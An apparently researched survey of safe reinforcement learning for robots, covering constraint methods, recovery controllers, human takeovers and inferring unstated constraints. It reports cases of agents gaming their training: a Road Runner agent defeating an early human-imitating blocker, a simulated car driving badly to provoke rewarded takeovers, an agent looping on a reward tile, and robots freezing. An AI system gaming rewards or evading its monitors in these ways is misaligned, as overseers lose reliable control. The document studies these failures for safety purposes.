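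Suppose p is 0.25 and a joint exceeds its torque limit by half as much as the worst recent case. Then δ is 0.125, and ten such steps in a row, which take a fifth of a second on this robot, reduce the reward that follows to 26% of its value. Dividing by the largest recent violation keeps δ from shrinking as the robot improves and its violations get smaller. Exceeding the limit by 1 Nm gives a δ four times as large when the worst recent violation is 1 Nm as when it is 4 Nm. The method assumes that rewards are never negative. If they were, a violation could increase the robot's total reward, as it did for the delivery robot that avoided further step penalties by crashing.

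In simulation on flat ground, CaT earned a total reward of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, averaged over four training runs. P3O, a constrained algorithm that applies a penalty only while a constraint's limit is exceeded, earned 593.2 and exceeded the torque limit 8% of the time. Two stricter versions of CaT earned no reward. One cut off all future reward at any violation, and the other set p to 1 for every constraint. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that an untrained robot always violates some constraint and so never receives any reward to learn from. The drone policies whose runs ended at the first violation also failed to converge.

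The two methods were probably not tuned equally. The researchers wrote their own version of P3O and had to turn two of its constraints, on the timing of steps and the number of feet on the ground, into rewards to get it to learn. They also compared the methods after a fixed amount of training, so P3O may just learn more slowly. The experiment compares two ways of enforcing constraints and does not include a policy trained with ordinary penalties.

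CaT was then tested on the physical robot, using stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. Each result below is an average over four obstacles, with 40 attempts at each.

| Version of CaT | Obstacle crossed | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for following the commanded speed | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Constraint on following the commanded speed | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style constraints active on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

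The torque limit held fairly well on rough terrain, even though the robot had to tilt and lift itself. The last row suggests caution about adding more limits. A robot that tries to keep its body level cannot easily climb a platform, and the extra style constraints coincided with seven times as many torque violations. The tests did not cover faulty vision, because motion-capture cameras tracked the robot's position and the researchers supplied the shape of the obstacles.

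### Three rewards and eleven constraints

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) compared constraints with ordinary penalties in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*. Their reward has one term each for following commands, using little torque and moving smoothly. Six of their eleven constraints limit how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its range or any part other than a foot touching the ground. The other five limit the average of a quantity, such as the speed at which the feet slip.

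Their algorithm is a modified version of Interior-point Policy Optimization. It maximises

R(π) + (1/t) × Σ log(dₖ − Cₖ(π))

where dₖ − Cₖ(π) is the room left under limit k and t sets how sharply the barrier rises. The logarithm drops steeply as that room shrinks, which pushes the policy away from a limit before it crosses it. An untrained policy is already over several limits, where the logarithm is undefined. The algorithm therefore sets each limit slightly above the current cost and tightens it as the policy improves.

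Kim and colleagues trained six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas in simulation, and all seven robots satisfied every constraint. They also took two of the quadrupeds, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, over slippery slopes, stairs, loose planks and a moving cart. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo, joint angles were out of range 0.7% of the time, joint speeds 0.1% and torques 0.2%, each against a limit of 2.5%. The robot's own sensors can check these three limits directly, but Raibo's figure for unwanted body contact, 0.2%, comes from simulation. The limit for such contact was also 2.5%, which at 100 commands per second would still permit it on two or three control steps in an average second.

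The constraints also held when the researchers doubled the weight on torque or smoothness in the reward. A fixed penalty might have failed here, as the satellite example showed.

The comparison with penalties used a reward with twelve terms, tuned at length on Raibo. In the first comparison, the penalties did slightly better, with an error in following commands of 0.359, compared with 0.498 for the constraint method. Most of the difference came from the formula for the speed reward. When both methods used the same kind of formula, the constraint method's error fell to 0.367. With enough tuning, the two approaches performed about equally well.

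The two set-ups performed differently when the researchers moved them to Anymal C, a robot twice as heavy with differently shaped legs. The researchers kept the same reward weights, except for an automatic correction of the torque term for the robot's mass. The policy with constraints still followed commands well, but the one with penalties followed them poorly and moved its hips far from their normal position. The change of body had altered the sizes of the individual penalties, so the old weights no longer balanced them.

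This is good evidence that limits carry over to a new robot more easily than weights do, though the comparison was not quite even. The constraint method could use Anymal C's joint speed and torque limits from a standard description file, while the penalty method kept weights chosen for Raibo. The researchers measured command following and posture, but not how often each policy broke a safety limit.

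A simpler task illustrates the tuning work. A robot had to trot forwards at more than 1 m/s, but at first it scraped its body, slipped and used the wrong gait.

| Stage | Speed reward | Unwanted contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalties, after nine rounds | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Constraints, after three rounds | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

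With penalties, the engineer had to raise the weight on body contact from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000 to stop the contact. A weight of 10,000 on foot slip also worked, but it reduced the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so the engineer went back to 1,000. The penalty for a wrong gait then made the slipping slightly worse again. With constraints, the first limit chosen for each problem was good enough.

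The ratio of nine to three shouldn't be taken literally. An engineer who started with larger weights would have needed fewer rounds, and the researchers already knew the 2.5% limit for body contact and gait from their main experiments, where they used it for several constraints. The example still supports the earlier point that a limit, such as 0.1 m/s of foot slip, is easier to choose than a weight, such as 1,000.

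Constraint methods also have settings that need tuning. When Kim and colleagues made the parameter t ten times larger, unwanted body motion rose to 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. When they made it ten times smaller, the robot stayed well within every limit but followed commands less closely. But a single value worked for all seven robots, so t may need tuning only once.

### An energy limit on a humanoid

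Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put more effort into the penalty side of their comparison. In *ECO*, they trained BRUCE, a 70 cm, 4.8 kg humanoid, to walk on little energy. One version used an adjustable multiplier to limit motor energy to 60 joules in a 24-second walk at 0.1 m/s, and had a second constraint to keep the gait symmetrical. The other version subtracted energy use from the reward, and the researchers tried nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1.

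None of the nine penalty settings gave a good result. With low weights the robot wasted energy, and with high ones it was unstable and often fell. Over ten training runs, the version with the constraint settled at an average of 60 joules and rarely fell. On the physical robot, the constrained policy used about 2.3 times less energy than the policy trained with penalties and 6 times less than a conventional controller that plans each movement with a model.

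The experiment concerns energy use. Both versions kept ordinary penalties for self-collisions and for foot forces above 50 newtons, so the result doesn't show which method would have prevented collisions better. It matters for safety mainly because high weights on the energy penalty caused falls, which shows that penalizing one kind of harm can make another kind more likely.

The tuning of the penalty and constraint versions was closer to equal than in the quadruped studies, and the constraint also needed a search. The researchers started from the penalty policy's results and adjusted the energy limit step by step, which took about four hours per search. Faster walking needed higher limits, of 70 joules at 0.15 m/s and 80 joules at 0.2 m/s. For symmetry, they gave the penalty version only one weight.

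The failure of all nine weights is somewhat surprising, since a multiplier that has settled is itself a weight on energy. Timing may explain this. The multiplier in ECO starts at zero, so the robot can learn to stand and walk before energy use is heavily penalized, whereas a fixed weight applies in full while the robot is still learning to stand. Solo-12's gradually rising p and the loose early limits of Kim and colleagues also give a robot time to learn before the constraints tighten. Because Huang and colleagues kept every penalty weight fixed during training, their experiment cannot separate the benefit of a constraint from the benefit of introducing it gradually. Testing a penalty that grows over time would be easy and useful.

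Training became less stable when Huang and colleagues added more constraints, including the sets used on quadrupeds. They suggest that a humanoid has fewer acceptable ways of moving than a quadruped, which leaves less room for extra constraints. They may be right, but the simulated Atlas, also a humanoid, met all eleven constraints of Kim and colleagues. The two studies used different algorithms, robots and constraints, so the number of legs is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

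Training exposed BRUCE to brief pushes of up to 100 newtons, changes in floor friction, and payload changes of up to half a kilogram, about a tenth of the robot's weight. The finished policy also walked steadily in two simulators not used in training, so it is less likely to depend on the quirks of one simulator. A heavier load or a harder push than any in training would be a stronger test.

### Taking over before a fall

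A physical robot must fall to learn from a penalty for falling. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives a quadruped two policies. A learner policy practises the task, and a recovery policy takes over when the robot is close to falling, for example when its body tilts by more than 15 degrees or moves sideways too fast. The recovery policy returns control once a simple model of the robot predicts that the learner can continue for a short time without triggering another takeover.

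The training record pairs the learner's proposed action with the outcome and subtracts 1 point whenever the recovery policy is in control. Unlike the drone's correction penalty, this deduction is fixed, so a slight wobble is penalized as much as a near fall.

In four simulated tasks, the method led to 48.6% fewer falls on average than the comparison methods, with a similar or higher reward. One of those methods subtracted a penalty for each fall, and Yang and colleagues report that finding a good penalty took significant effort. However, their own method started with knowledge the others lacked, because the researchers had trained its recovery policy in advance and chosen the policy's triggers with the help of balance theory and trials on a real robot. This preparation partly explains the lower number of falls.

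They also varied the triggers and the prediction time in a task called catwalk, where the robot walks with its left and right feet close together.

| Setting | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard triggers, no prediction | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| Standard triggers, 0.16 s prediction | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Standard triggers, 0.32 s prediction | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
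| Strictest triggers, 0.16 s prediction | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Doubling the prediction time from 0.16 to 0.32 seconds reduced falls by 39% and the reward by 9%. The strictest triggers reduced the reward by 57% and falls by only 18%, probably because the recovery policy interrupted the learner too often for it to practise. Recovery RL, an earlier method in which a neural network predicts danger, intervened most often but still had the most falls. Frequent intervention therefore does not show that a method is safe if the interventions happen at the wrong moments.

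The physical robot, a Unitree A1, learned an energy-saving gait in 45 minutes and the catwalk in 29 minutes without falling. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports that the robot fell four times in the harder task of balancing on two legs, even though its policy had already been trained in simulation. On the real robot, the researchers replaced the learned recovery policy with a conventional controller, which worked better. They also dropped the prediction step to save computing time, and the controller instead kept control for one second after each takeover.

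During training, the share of steps under recovery control fell from 20% to almost 0% for the energy-saving gait, but only from 82.5% to 67.5% for two-leg balance. The gait policy had learned to walk almost unaided in its training conditions. The balance policy still relied on the recovery controller for about two thirds of steps, so the robot would probably fall over without it. The reward for two-leg balance, which measures body height and adds a bonus for staying up, does not reflect this reliance.

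Yang and colleagues did not run the full comparison on hardware because, without a recovery policy, the robot would have fallen before completing the ten practice runs needed for a single update. They report one figure for Recovery RL, from the catwalk task. That method also avoided falls during the first update, but it left the robot little time to practise because the recovery policy was in control for 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for the new method.

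Training in simulation exposed the recovery policy to random pushes, which partly prepared it for disturbances, but it coped less well with an unfamiliar gait. The robot fell in 9.5% of its training runs for pacing, in which both legs on one side move together, and in about 2.5% for catwalk. The researchers attribute this to the sudden change of gait when the recovery policy takes over.

### Robots that stop moving

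A robot can also avoid accidents by doing nothing. The simulated two-legged runner described earlier stood still when the multiplier on its torque was too high. Similarly, when Solo-12 was rewarded for following the commanded speed, it often would not climb real stairs sideways, where its terrain map showed less of what was ahead. It succeeded in 42.5% of attempts.

When Chane-Sane and colleagues turned the speed command into a constraint, the success rate doubled to 85%. A speed error of more than 0.2 m/s now counted as a violation, so the robot could no longer satisfy every constraint by standing still. But it also strained its motors more, exceeding the torque limit 1.8% of the time instead of 0.3%. The researchers suggest that the second policy explored unsafe behaviour more readily in order to meet the speed constraint. A designer can discourage freezing this way, but has to check which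 other limits the robot then breaks.

The effect of safety constraints on learning speed also depends on whether the task pushes the robot towards its limits. *Handling Long-Term Constraints And Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, 2024) extends ATACOM, which allows only movements within the constraints, so that the robot learns some of the constraints from experience. In tests on a balancing pole, a wheeled robot and an air-hockey robot, the extended method was safer during training than existing constrained algorithms. It learned more slowly when the best behaviour was already within the limits, and faster when the task and the limits conflicted. Günster searched over learning rates on every task, with ten training runs per setting.

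In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) write that a low collision penalty can make a robot reckless on its way to a target, while a high one can discourage it from exploring at all. They state this as the motivation for their work, not as a measured result. Their method learns which actions make a crash unavoidable, such as accelerating when it is already too late to brake, and blocks those actions during training. In simulated mazes, this led to higher rewards in fewer rounds of training.

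The mazes and staircases in these experiments contained no people, who move unpredictably and react to the robot. None of the experiments tested whether a penalty that works in a quiet corridor still works in a crowded one, but the delivery robot example shows how it could fail. Suppose the long route is closed and the robot can decline a delivery for 0 points. With a collision penalty of 50 and a collision rate of 10%, the short route returns 6 − 0.1 × 50 = 1 on average, so the robot accepts every delivery and hits someone on one in ten. If the corridor becomes busier and the collision rate doubles, the average return drops to −4 and the robot declines every delivery.

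Under a limit of one collision in 20 jobs, a robot trained for each corridor would accept half of the jobs in the quieter one and a quarter in the busier one. It would accept fewer jobs as a corridor got busier, instead of refusing them all, but it would still hit people at the permitted rate. With the fixed penalty, the robot would have no collisions in the busier corridor because it would refuse every job there, so an evaluation also has to count the parcels delivered.

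## Experiments with people who intervene

The recovery controller on the Unitree A1 took over at fixed thresholds, whereas a human supervisor takes over when the robot's behaviour looks wrong. What the robot learns then depends on the person's judgement and reaction time, and on how the training code uses the takeover.

### What a takeover adds to the training data

Suppose the delivery robot drives towards someone in the corridor. A supervisor takes the controls, waits 2 steps until the person has gone, and hands control back. The recording contains the robot's approach, its overridden command to drive on, and the supervisor's 2 steps of waiting. It contains no collision, so the data don't show what the supervisor prevented.

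| Use of the takeover | What training does | What the robot can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Copies the supervisor's actions | To wait when someone is in the way |
| Negative reward | Subtracts a point at the step before the takeover | To avoid situations in which people take over |
| Label for the rejected action | Marks the overridden command as bad | Not to drive on in that situation |
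| None (discarded) | Deletes the supervisor's steps | Nothing about the danger |

Discarding the takeover biases the data, because in the remaining data the robot often drives towards people and never hits one. Orseau and Armstrong warned about this kind of bias.

Takeovers also supply the examples of recovery that ALVINN's recordings lacked, since each one begins where the robot's own mistakes have led.

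### Training a classifier to replace the supervisor

An early experiment used Atari games instead of robots. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) slowed the games down and had a person watch every frame for about 4.5 hours. When the agent was about to cause a "catastrophe", the person blocked the action and the agent received a penalty. A neural network then learned to imitate these decisions and replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

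The researchers chose catastrophes that a supervisor could prevent at the last moment without being good at the game. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level.

The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001. The agent had learned to defeat an early version of the blocker. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the retrained blocker reduced the death rate to a twentieth of the early version's.

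Saunders and colleagues estimated the cost of human labelling with a simple formula:

supervision time = time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

When a robot is already fairly safe, a person has to watch it for longer to collect examples of what to block. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds to check each frame, and the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 frames, so collecting the 120 examples the blocker needed took about 4.4 hours. Later in training, the agent attempted a catastrophe only about once every 100,000 frames. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

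The researchers also tested whether penalties could replace the blocker. After human oversight ended, another agent still received a penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing blocked its actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but it never stopped causing them completely.

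In Pong, the agent still attempted 0.012 catastrophes per game with the blocker in place, or about one every 80 games, because it forgot how to avoid them. An agent that avoids catastrophes gets little new experience of them, and further training can erase what it has learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its most likely action. Engineers who remove a supervisor should therefore test the exact policy they will deploy, and test it again if it keeps learning.

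### Copying the person or avoiding the takeover

A person who corrects a robot needs to feel the effect of each correction. DAgger, an older imitation learning method, can switch control between person and robot at random, which may feel to drivers like a delay in the steering. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the driver decide when to take over and when to hand control back. It trains the policy only on the steps under human control, using them as demonstrations.

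Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car, with a safety driver on board, that had to weave between simulated parked vehicles on a two-lane road. The policy first learned from 10,000 recorded human actions and then trained for five more rounds, most of which added 2,000 corrections each. In the final test without corrections, it had no collisions and never left the road. A policy trained with DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while one trained with plain behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times. The collision rates imply that these two policies drove only about a kilometre each, and Kelly and colleagues caution that the test was too small for firm conclusions. They did not report how often drivers took over, but mention that the last round produced fewer corrections because the policy needed less help.

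Copying corrections works badly if the person is a poor driver or reacts late. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a robot that copies the driver learns to slam on the brakes too, when it would be better to avoid the situation. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the takeover itself as the reward signal. The step before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the person has to recognise a mistake but does not have to correct it well.

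The simulated experiments separately varied the supervisor's skill at the task and its judgment of when to step in. The table shows results for a two-legged walker whose simulated supervisor scored only about 20 when controlling it alone, compared with 100 for a reference expert.

| Method | When the supervisor takes over | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | When its action differs enough from the robot's | 11.9 |
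| RLIF | At random | 19.1 |
| RLIF | Based on poor judgement | 33.6 |
| RLIF | Based on moderate judgement | 66.8 |
| RLIF | Based on good judgement | 102.9 |

A supervisor who had good judgement but could barely do the task trained a policy that could do it very well. This mix of good judgement and poor skill is plausible for robot arms, because people often steer them clumsily but can easily see when something is going wrong.

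Luo and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible return:

robot's shortfall ≤ min(judge's shortfall, person's shortfall) + δε/(1 − γ)

The person's shortfall measures how well the person does the task, and the judge's shortfall measures how well the policy that the person uses as a standard does it. δ is how much worse the robot's action must look before the person steps in, ε is how often the robot's actions differ from those of the person or the standard, and γ is the discount factor. For DAgger, the limit contains only the person's shortfall, so good judgement does not help. The result assumes that the person usually steps in when an action is clearly worse and usually does not otherwise. It compares worst cases, so it does not guarantee that RLIF does better on every task.

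On a physical robot arm, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in about 20 minutes and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth and succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. The researchers gave no takeover rates for the arm, but in a simulation of a robot hand rotating a pen, the takeover rate fell as the success rate rose.

RLIF's reward has no term for the task, so a robot that stands still earns the maximum reward of 0 unless someone takes over because it is making no progress. The arm's operator stepped in when the robot performed poorly, but a supervisor who stepped in only to prevent accidents could easily teach a robot to freeze.

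### Labelling the action that the person rejected

In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) rewarded a simulated car for every step under human control, since those steps show good behaviour. The car learned to drive badly so that the person would take over and it would earn the reward.

Their own method assigns values to actions instead of rewards to steps, so it needs no reward function. While the person is in control, training pushes the value of the person's action towards 1 and the value of the action the car proposed towards −1. The rest of the time, it uses the ordinary Q-learning update with a reward of zero, which spreads these values to earlier steps.

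The researchers compared several methods in a driving simulator with heavy traffic. People supervised the first four methods in the table for 40,000 to 51,000 steps. TD3 trained on an ordinary reward function for a million steps without human supervision and lost 1 point for each crash.

| Method | Training steps under human control | Reached the destination alone | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|
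| HG-DAgger | 76% | 4.5% | 1.98 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 79% | 46.5% | 1.46 |
| Human-AI Copilot Optimization | 48% | 13.9% | 1.65 |
| Proxy value propagation | 37% | 85.7% | 0.90 |
| TD3 | None | 70% | 0.47 |
| Human driver | Not applicable | 97% | 0.39 |

Proxy value propagation needed the least human control and reached the destination more often than any other learned policy in the table. But without a person supervising, it crashed about twice as often as TD3. A high success rate doesn't show that the car has learned to drive as safely as its supervisor. The comparison also has some weaknesses. The researchers reported the best version saved during each training run, and they repeated the human experiments fewer times than the automatic ones.

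Peng and colleagues emphasise that the car crashed far less often during training with human supervision, 77 times compared with 1,740 for TD3. However, TD3 trained for 25 times as many steps, and its crash rate was slightly lower, at 1.7 per thousand steps compared with 1.9 for the supervised car. Supervision clearly shortened training, but these figures do not show that it made each step safer. The comparison may be unfair to supervision, because TD3's average includes a long period in which it could already drive fairly well.

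### Corrections combined with a task reward

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined human corrections with a reward for finishing the task. Their system, HIL-SERL, trains robot arms for jobs such as inserting computer memory and assembling furniture. A classifier uses camera images to detect when the task is complete and gives the reward. The operator can take over at any time with a 3D mouse.

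HIL-SERL keeps two data stores, one for demonstrations and one for everything recorded during practice. Corrections go into both stores, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its data from each store, so a correction has more influence than one of the robot's own steps. A takeover carries no penalty, and the robot can improve on the person's actions if another approach earns the reward sooner.

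After training, which took 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks, the robots succeeded in all 100 test trials of each individual task without help. The imitation baseline, which was HG-DAgger for most tasks, succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL. To test the value of takeovers, the researchers trained a version with 200 demonstrations but no takeovers. It inserted computer memory in 48% of attempts and never assembled a car dashboard, but it flipped an object in a pan every time.

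The researchers measured the intervention rate as the share of time steps under human control, averaged over the last 20 runs. The rate fell to 0% for HIL-SERL but did not fall consistently for HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger's success rate during training was misleading because it included runs that the operator had rescued.

Operators can also distort what HIL-SERL learns. Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long interventions that finish the task for the robot, especially early in training. These interventions make the robot overestimate the value of the situations in which the operator took over, and they can make training unstable.

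The perfect success rate doesn't measure how safely the robots moved. Apart from a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements, the reward depends only on finishing the task. A low-level controller limited the arm's commands during contact tasks. A robot trained with the same reward but a different controller would lack that safeguard.

Researchers have also used corrections to improve vision-language-action models, the large networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes two methods. ConRFT combines behaviour cloning with Q-learning to learn from little data, while HAPO uses human interventions to steer the model away from unsatisfactory motions. A related method, RaC, learns from human corrections how to recover from errors in long tasks. According to *Semantics-to-Contact*, the reinforcement learning methods have to learn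 the whole task and do not explicitly handle changes in what the cameras see. Supervising these models may also take a lot of human time, because the formula of Saunders and colleagues implies that if a model already makes few mistakes, a person must watch for a long time to collect each correction.

### Late, inconsistent and overcautious supervisors

A late takeover affects each method differently. RLIF's robot arm received 10 commands per second, so if its operator reacts 0.8 seconds after a mistake, the −1 penalty comes about eight steps after it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the mistake still receives about 92% of the penalty if it made the takeover inevitable. HG-DAgger learns only the last-moment rescue. Kelly and colleagues consider their method unsuitable where people cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

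In theory, proxy value propagation also handles late interventions poorly. If the person brakes at the last moment, braking gets a value of 1. Because the update uses the best action available at the next step, the step that led to the emergency gets a value close to γ, which is nearly as high. The car may therefore learn to brake in an emergency without learning to avoid the situations that cause one.

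A robot's behaviour can make its supervisor less reliable. Peng and colleagues tested a version of their car that added randomness to its actions. Its supervisors reported that it swerved too often and that they found it hard to respond when it suddenly drove towards the roadside. In one simulator, its success rate when driving without a supervisor was 20%, compared with 73% for the version without randomness.

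A cautious supervisor can teach a robot to prefer the more dangerous option. Suppose the delivery robot learns only from takeovers, as in RLIF, and chooses only its route. On the short route, the supervisor takes over in 10% of runs, each time to prevent a collision. On the long route, the supervisor takes over in 15% of runs because a doorway looks narrow, although the robot would always have got through. The robot learns to prefer the short route because it leads to fewer takeovers. Once the supervisor leaves, the robot hits someone in 10% of deliveries.

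Software could make takeovers more consistent. *UniIntervene++* (2026) has a learned agent decide when to intervene, which correction to make and when to return control, with a person as backup. The agent keeps learning along with the robot. Letting the agent decide removes disagreements between supervisors, but it can make its own mistakes, as the Road Runner blocker did. The person also has less to do and may stop paying attention.

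### What a falling intervention rate shows

The intervention rate can fall because the policy has improved or because the supervisor has become less attentive. The following example assumes that the supervisor takes over only when necessary and always acts correctly.

| Situation | Dangerous proposals by the robot | Takeovers | Dangerous actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 4% of steps | 3.8% | 0.2% |
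| Better policy, same attention | 2% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Same policy, less attention | 4% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

In both later situations, the intervention rate has halved, but the robot executes 21 times as many dangerous actions in the last row as in the one above it. Peng and colleagues derived a limit that keeps these causes apart:

expected unwanted actions ≤ (κ + εψ)/(1 − γ)

The left side is a discounted total over a run. ψ is the intervention rate, ε here is the person's own error rate, and κ is the share of steps in which the robot does something unwanted and the person does not step in. A lower ψ makes the limit smaller only if κ does not rise. Training logs contain ψ, but κ is hard to measure because nobody records missed interventions.

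Staying attentive also becomes harder as the policy improves. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the person watching Pong would have waited about two minutes between attempted catastrophes at first, and about 22 hours once the agent attempted one every 100,000 frames. Safety drivers in test cars have a similar problem. A low average rate of attempts can also hide relapses like the Pong agent's.

The operators in HIL-SERL also deliberately intervened less as the robot improved, so part of the fall in interventions is due to the training procedure. The 100 successful trials without a person are stronger evidence. But a run of 100 successes would still be fairly likely if the true failure rate were 1 or 2%, which is acceptable for inserting computer memory but not for driving near people.

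*ReF-HIL* (2026) trains a robot arm on five tasks with human corrections. It reports interventions as well as success without help, and tests some final policies separately with no person involved. Such tests are possible where a failure only damages a part. For a robot that could injure someone, a second person could instead review recordings from training and count the dangerous actions the supervisor missed, which would give at least a rough estimate of κ.

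## Experiments that recover unstated constraints from human behaviour

When a supervisor takes the controls, the recording shows when they objected, but an ordinary demonstration has no such marker. The couriers who always take the long route, for example, leave no record of the corridor they avoid. Researchers have tried several ways to infer such unstated constraints from people's behaviour.

### Inferring a ban from a detour

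Most methods assume that the demonstrator's reward is known and that the demonstrator is fairly good at earning it. If a path would have earned more and nobody took it, a constraint probably ruled it out. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a cartoon of two bridges. The lower bridge earns more reward because it is quicker, but in the real world a lion sits on it, so the expert takes the upper one. A robot trained in a simulator without the lion would take the lower bridge. If it sees the expert give up reward by taking the upper bridge, it can infer that it should avoid the lower one, even if it never finds out why.

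In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) infer constraints from human demonstrations. They assume that a person chooses each path with a probability proportional to e^R, where R is the path's return, so better paths are much more likely but mistakes remain possible. A constraint rules out some paths, which raises the probability of each remaining one. The algorithm looks for the constraint that makes the observed demonstrations most likely.

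Suppose the couriers, like the delivery robot, earn 10 for a delivery and lose 1 per step. They also have a third route through a loading yard, which takes 12 steps and gives a total reward of −2. All of them take the long route every time.

| Banned | Predicted use of short route | Predicted use of long route | Predicted use of yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Yard | 98.2% | 1.8% | None |
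| Short route | None | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Short route and yard | None | 100% | None |

Banning the short route raises the predicted use of the long route from 1.8% to 98.2%. Banning only the yard changes almost nothing, because a courier would rarely have gone that way.

The algorithm adds bans one at a time. At each step, it chooses the ban that removes the most probability from paths nobody took, without banning anything a demonstrator did. Scobee and Sastry proved that two bans chosen this way remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair. For longer lists, the figure never falls below about 63%.

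Without a stopping rule, the algorithm would eventually forbid everything that nobody happened to do. Scobee and Sastry therefore stop when a new ban improves the fit by less than a threshold. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed behaviour match. In the courier example, the first ban lowers the divergence from 4.02 to 0.02, so a second can improve it by at most 0.02. With the threshold of 0.1 from their main tests, the algorithm bans the short route but not the yard, and it cannot tell from these recordings whether the yard is also off limits.

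The same thing happened in the first test, on a nine-by-nine grid. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm recovered bans on squares, on a type of move and on a type of terrain. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban. The algorithm inferred fewer false bans when it had more demonstrations, and more when the threshold was lower. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred bans could fit the data closely yet often be wrong.

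In their second test, sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm first learned a reward from walks without the obstacle, then looked for constraints that explained the detours. It correctly predicted an obstacle in the middle. It did not mark every square the obstacle covered, but the squares it marked made people unlikely to visit the ones it missed. It also marked three squares that were free.

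The algorithm is not allowed to ban any behaviour that appears in the demonstrations, so it cannot recover a rule that even one demonstrator breaks once. If a single courier in a hurry uses the corridor, the algorithm cannot infer that the corridor is off limits. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this weakness, which matters for recordings of everyday work that nobody has sorted into good and bad examples.

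### Simulated robots and transfer to other bodies

A list of squares doesn't work for a robot with many joints. Anwar and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that scores every combination of state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps. First, a policy learns to earn as much of the known reward as it can under the current constraint, with an adjustable multiplier that weights the penalty for violations. Then the network lowers its scores for what this policy did and raises them for what the experts did. An extra term pulls all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

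Training the policy reveals gaps in the constraint because the policy exploits them. In one test, an agent was meant to drive around a track and earned 3 points each time it drove onto a golden tile. An agent trained on the reward alone moved back and forth on one tile and earned more than the experts, who drove around the track as intended. Adding the inferred constraint stopped this behaviour. In two other tests, simulated robots with two and four legs had to stay out of the region behind a line, although walking backwards was easier for them. The robots trained with inferred constraints performed about as well as the experts.

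Anwar and colleagues compared a new method for learning constraints with a variant of a standard imitation method. The two gave similar results until the researchers transferred the constraints from a four-legged robot to a simple robot that had to drive in a circle and to the four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Only the constraints from the new method let these robots reach expert performance. With the constraints from the imitation method, the robots broke no rules, so a count of violations alone would have rated those constraints as perfect. But they earned less reward than robots trained with no constraints, probably because too much was forbidden.

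The hidden rule in these robot tests was one straight line, and the network received only the robot's position when the researchers prepared a constraint for transfer. Real rules are rarely so simple. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of the gap between cars merging on a motorway, which can be small in slow, dense traffic and good weather but must be larger at high speed and in bad weather. They also warn that in the two-step training, the experts and the policy often visit the same safe states, which then get conflicting updates, and the network can end up forbidding some of them.

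The training loop also needs a simulator in which the policy can break rules that the network hasn't discovered yet. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) tries to avoid relying on recorded violations. Where necessary, it uses a learned model of the robot's movements to generate artificial examples of what the experts did not do. The method therefore depends partly on that model being accurate in places no expert visited. The experiments range from constraints with a known formula to mazes and simulated robots whose dynamics and constraints are both unknown.

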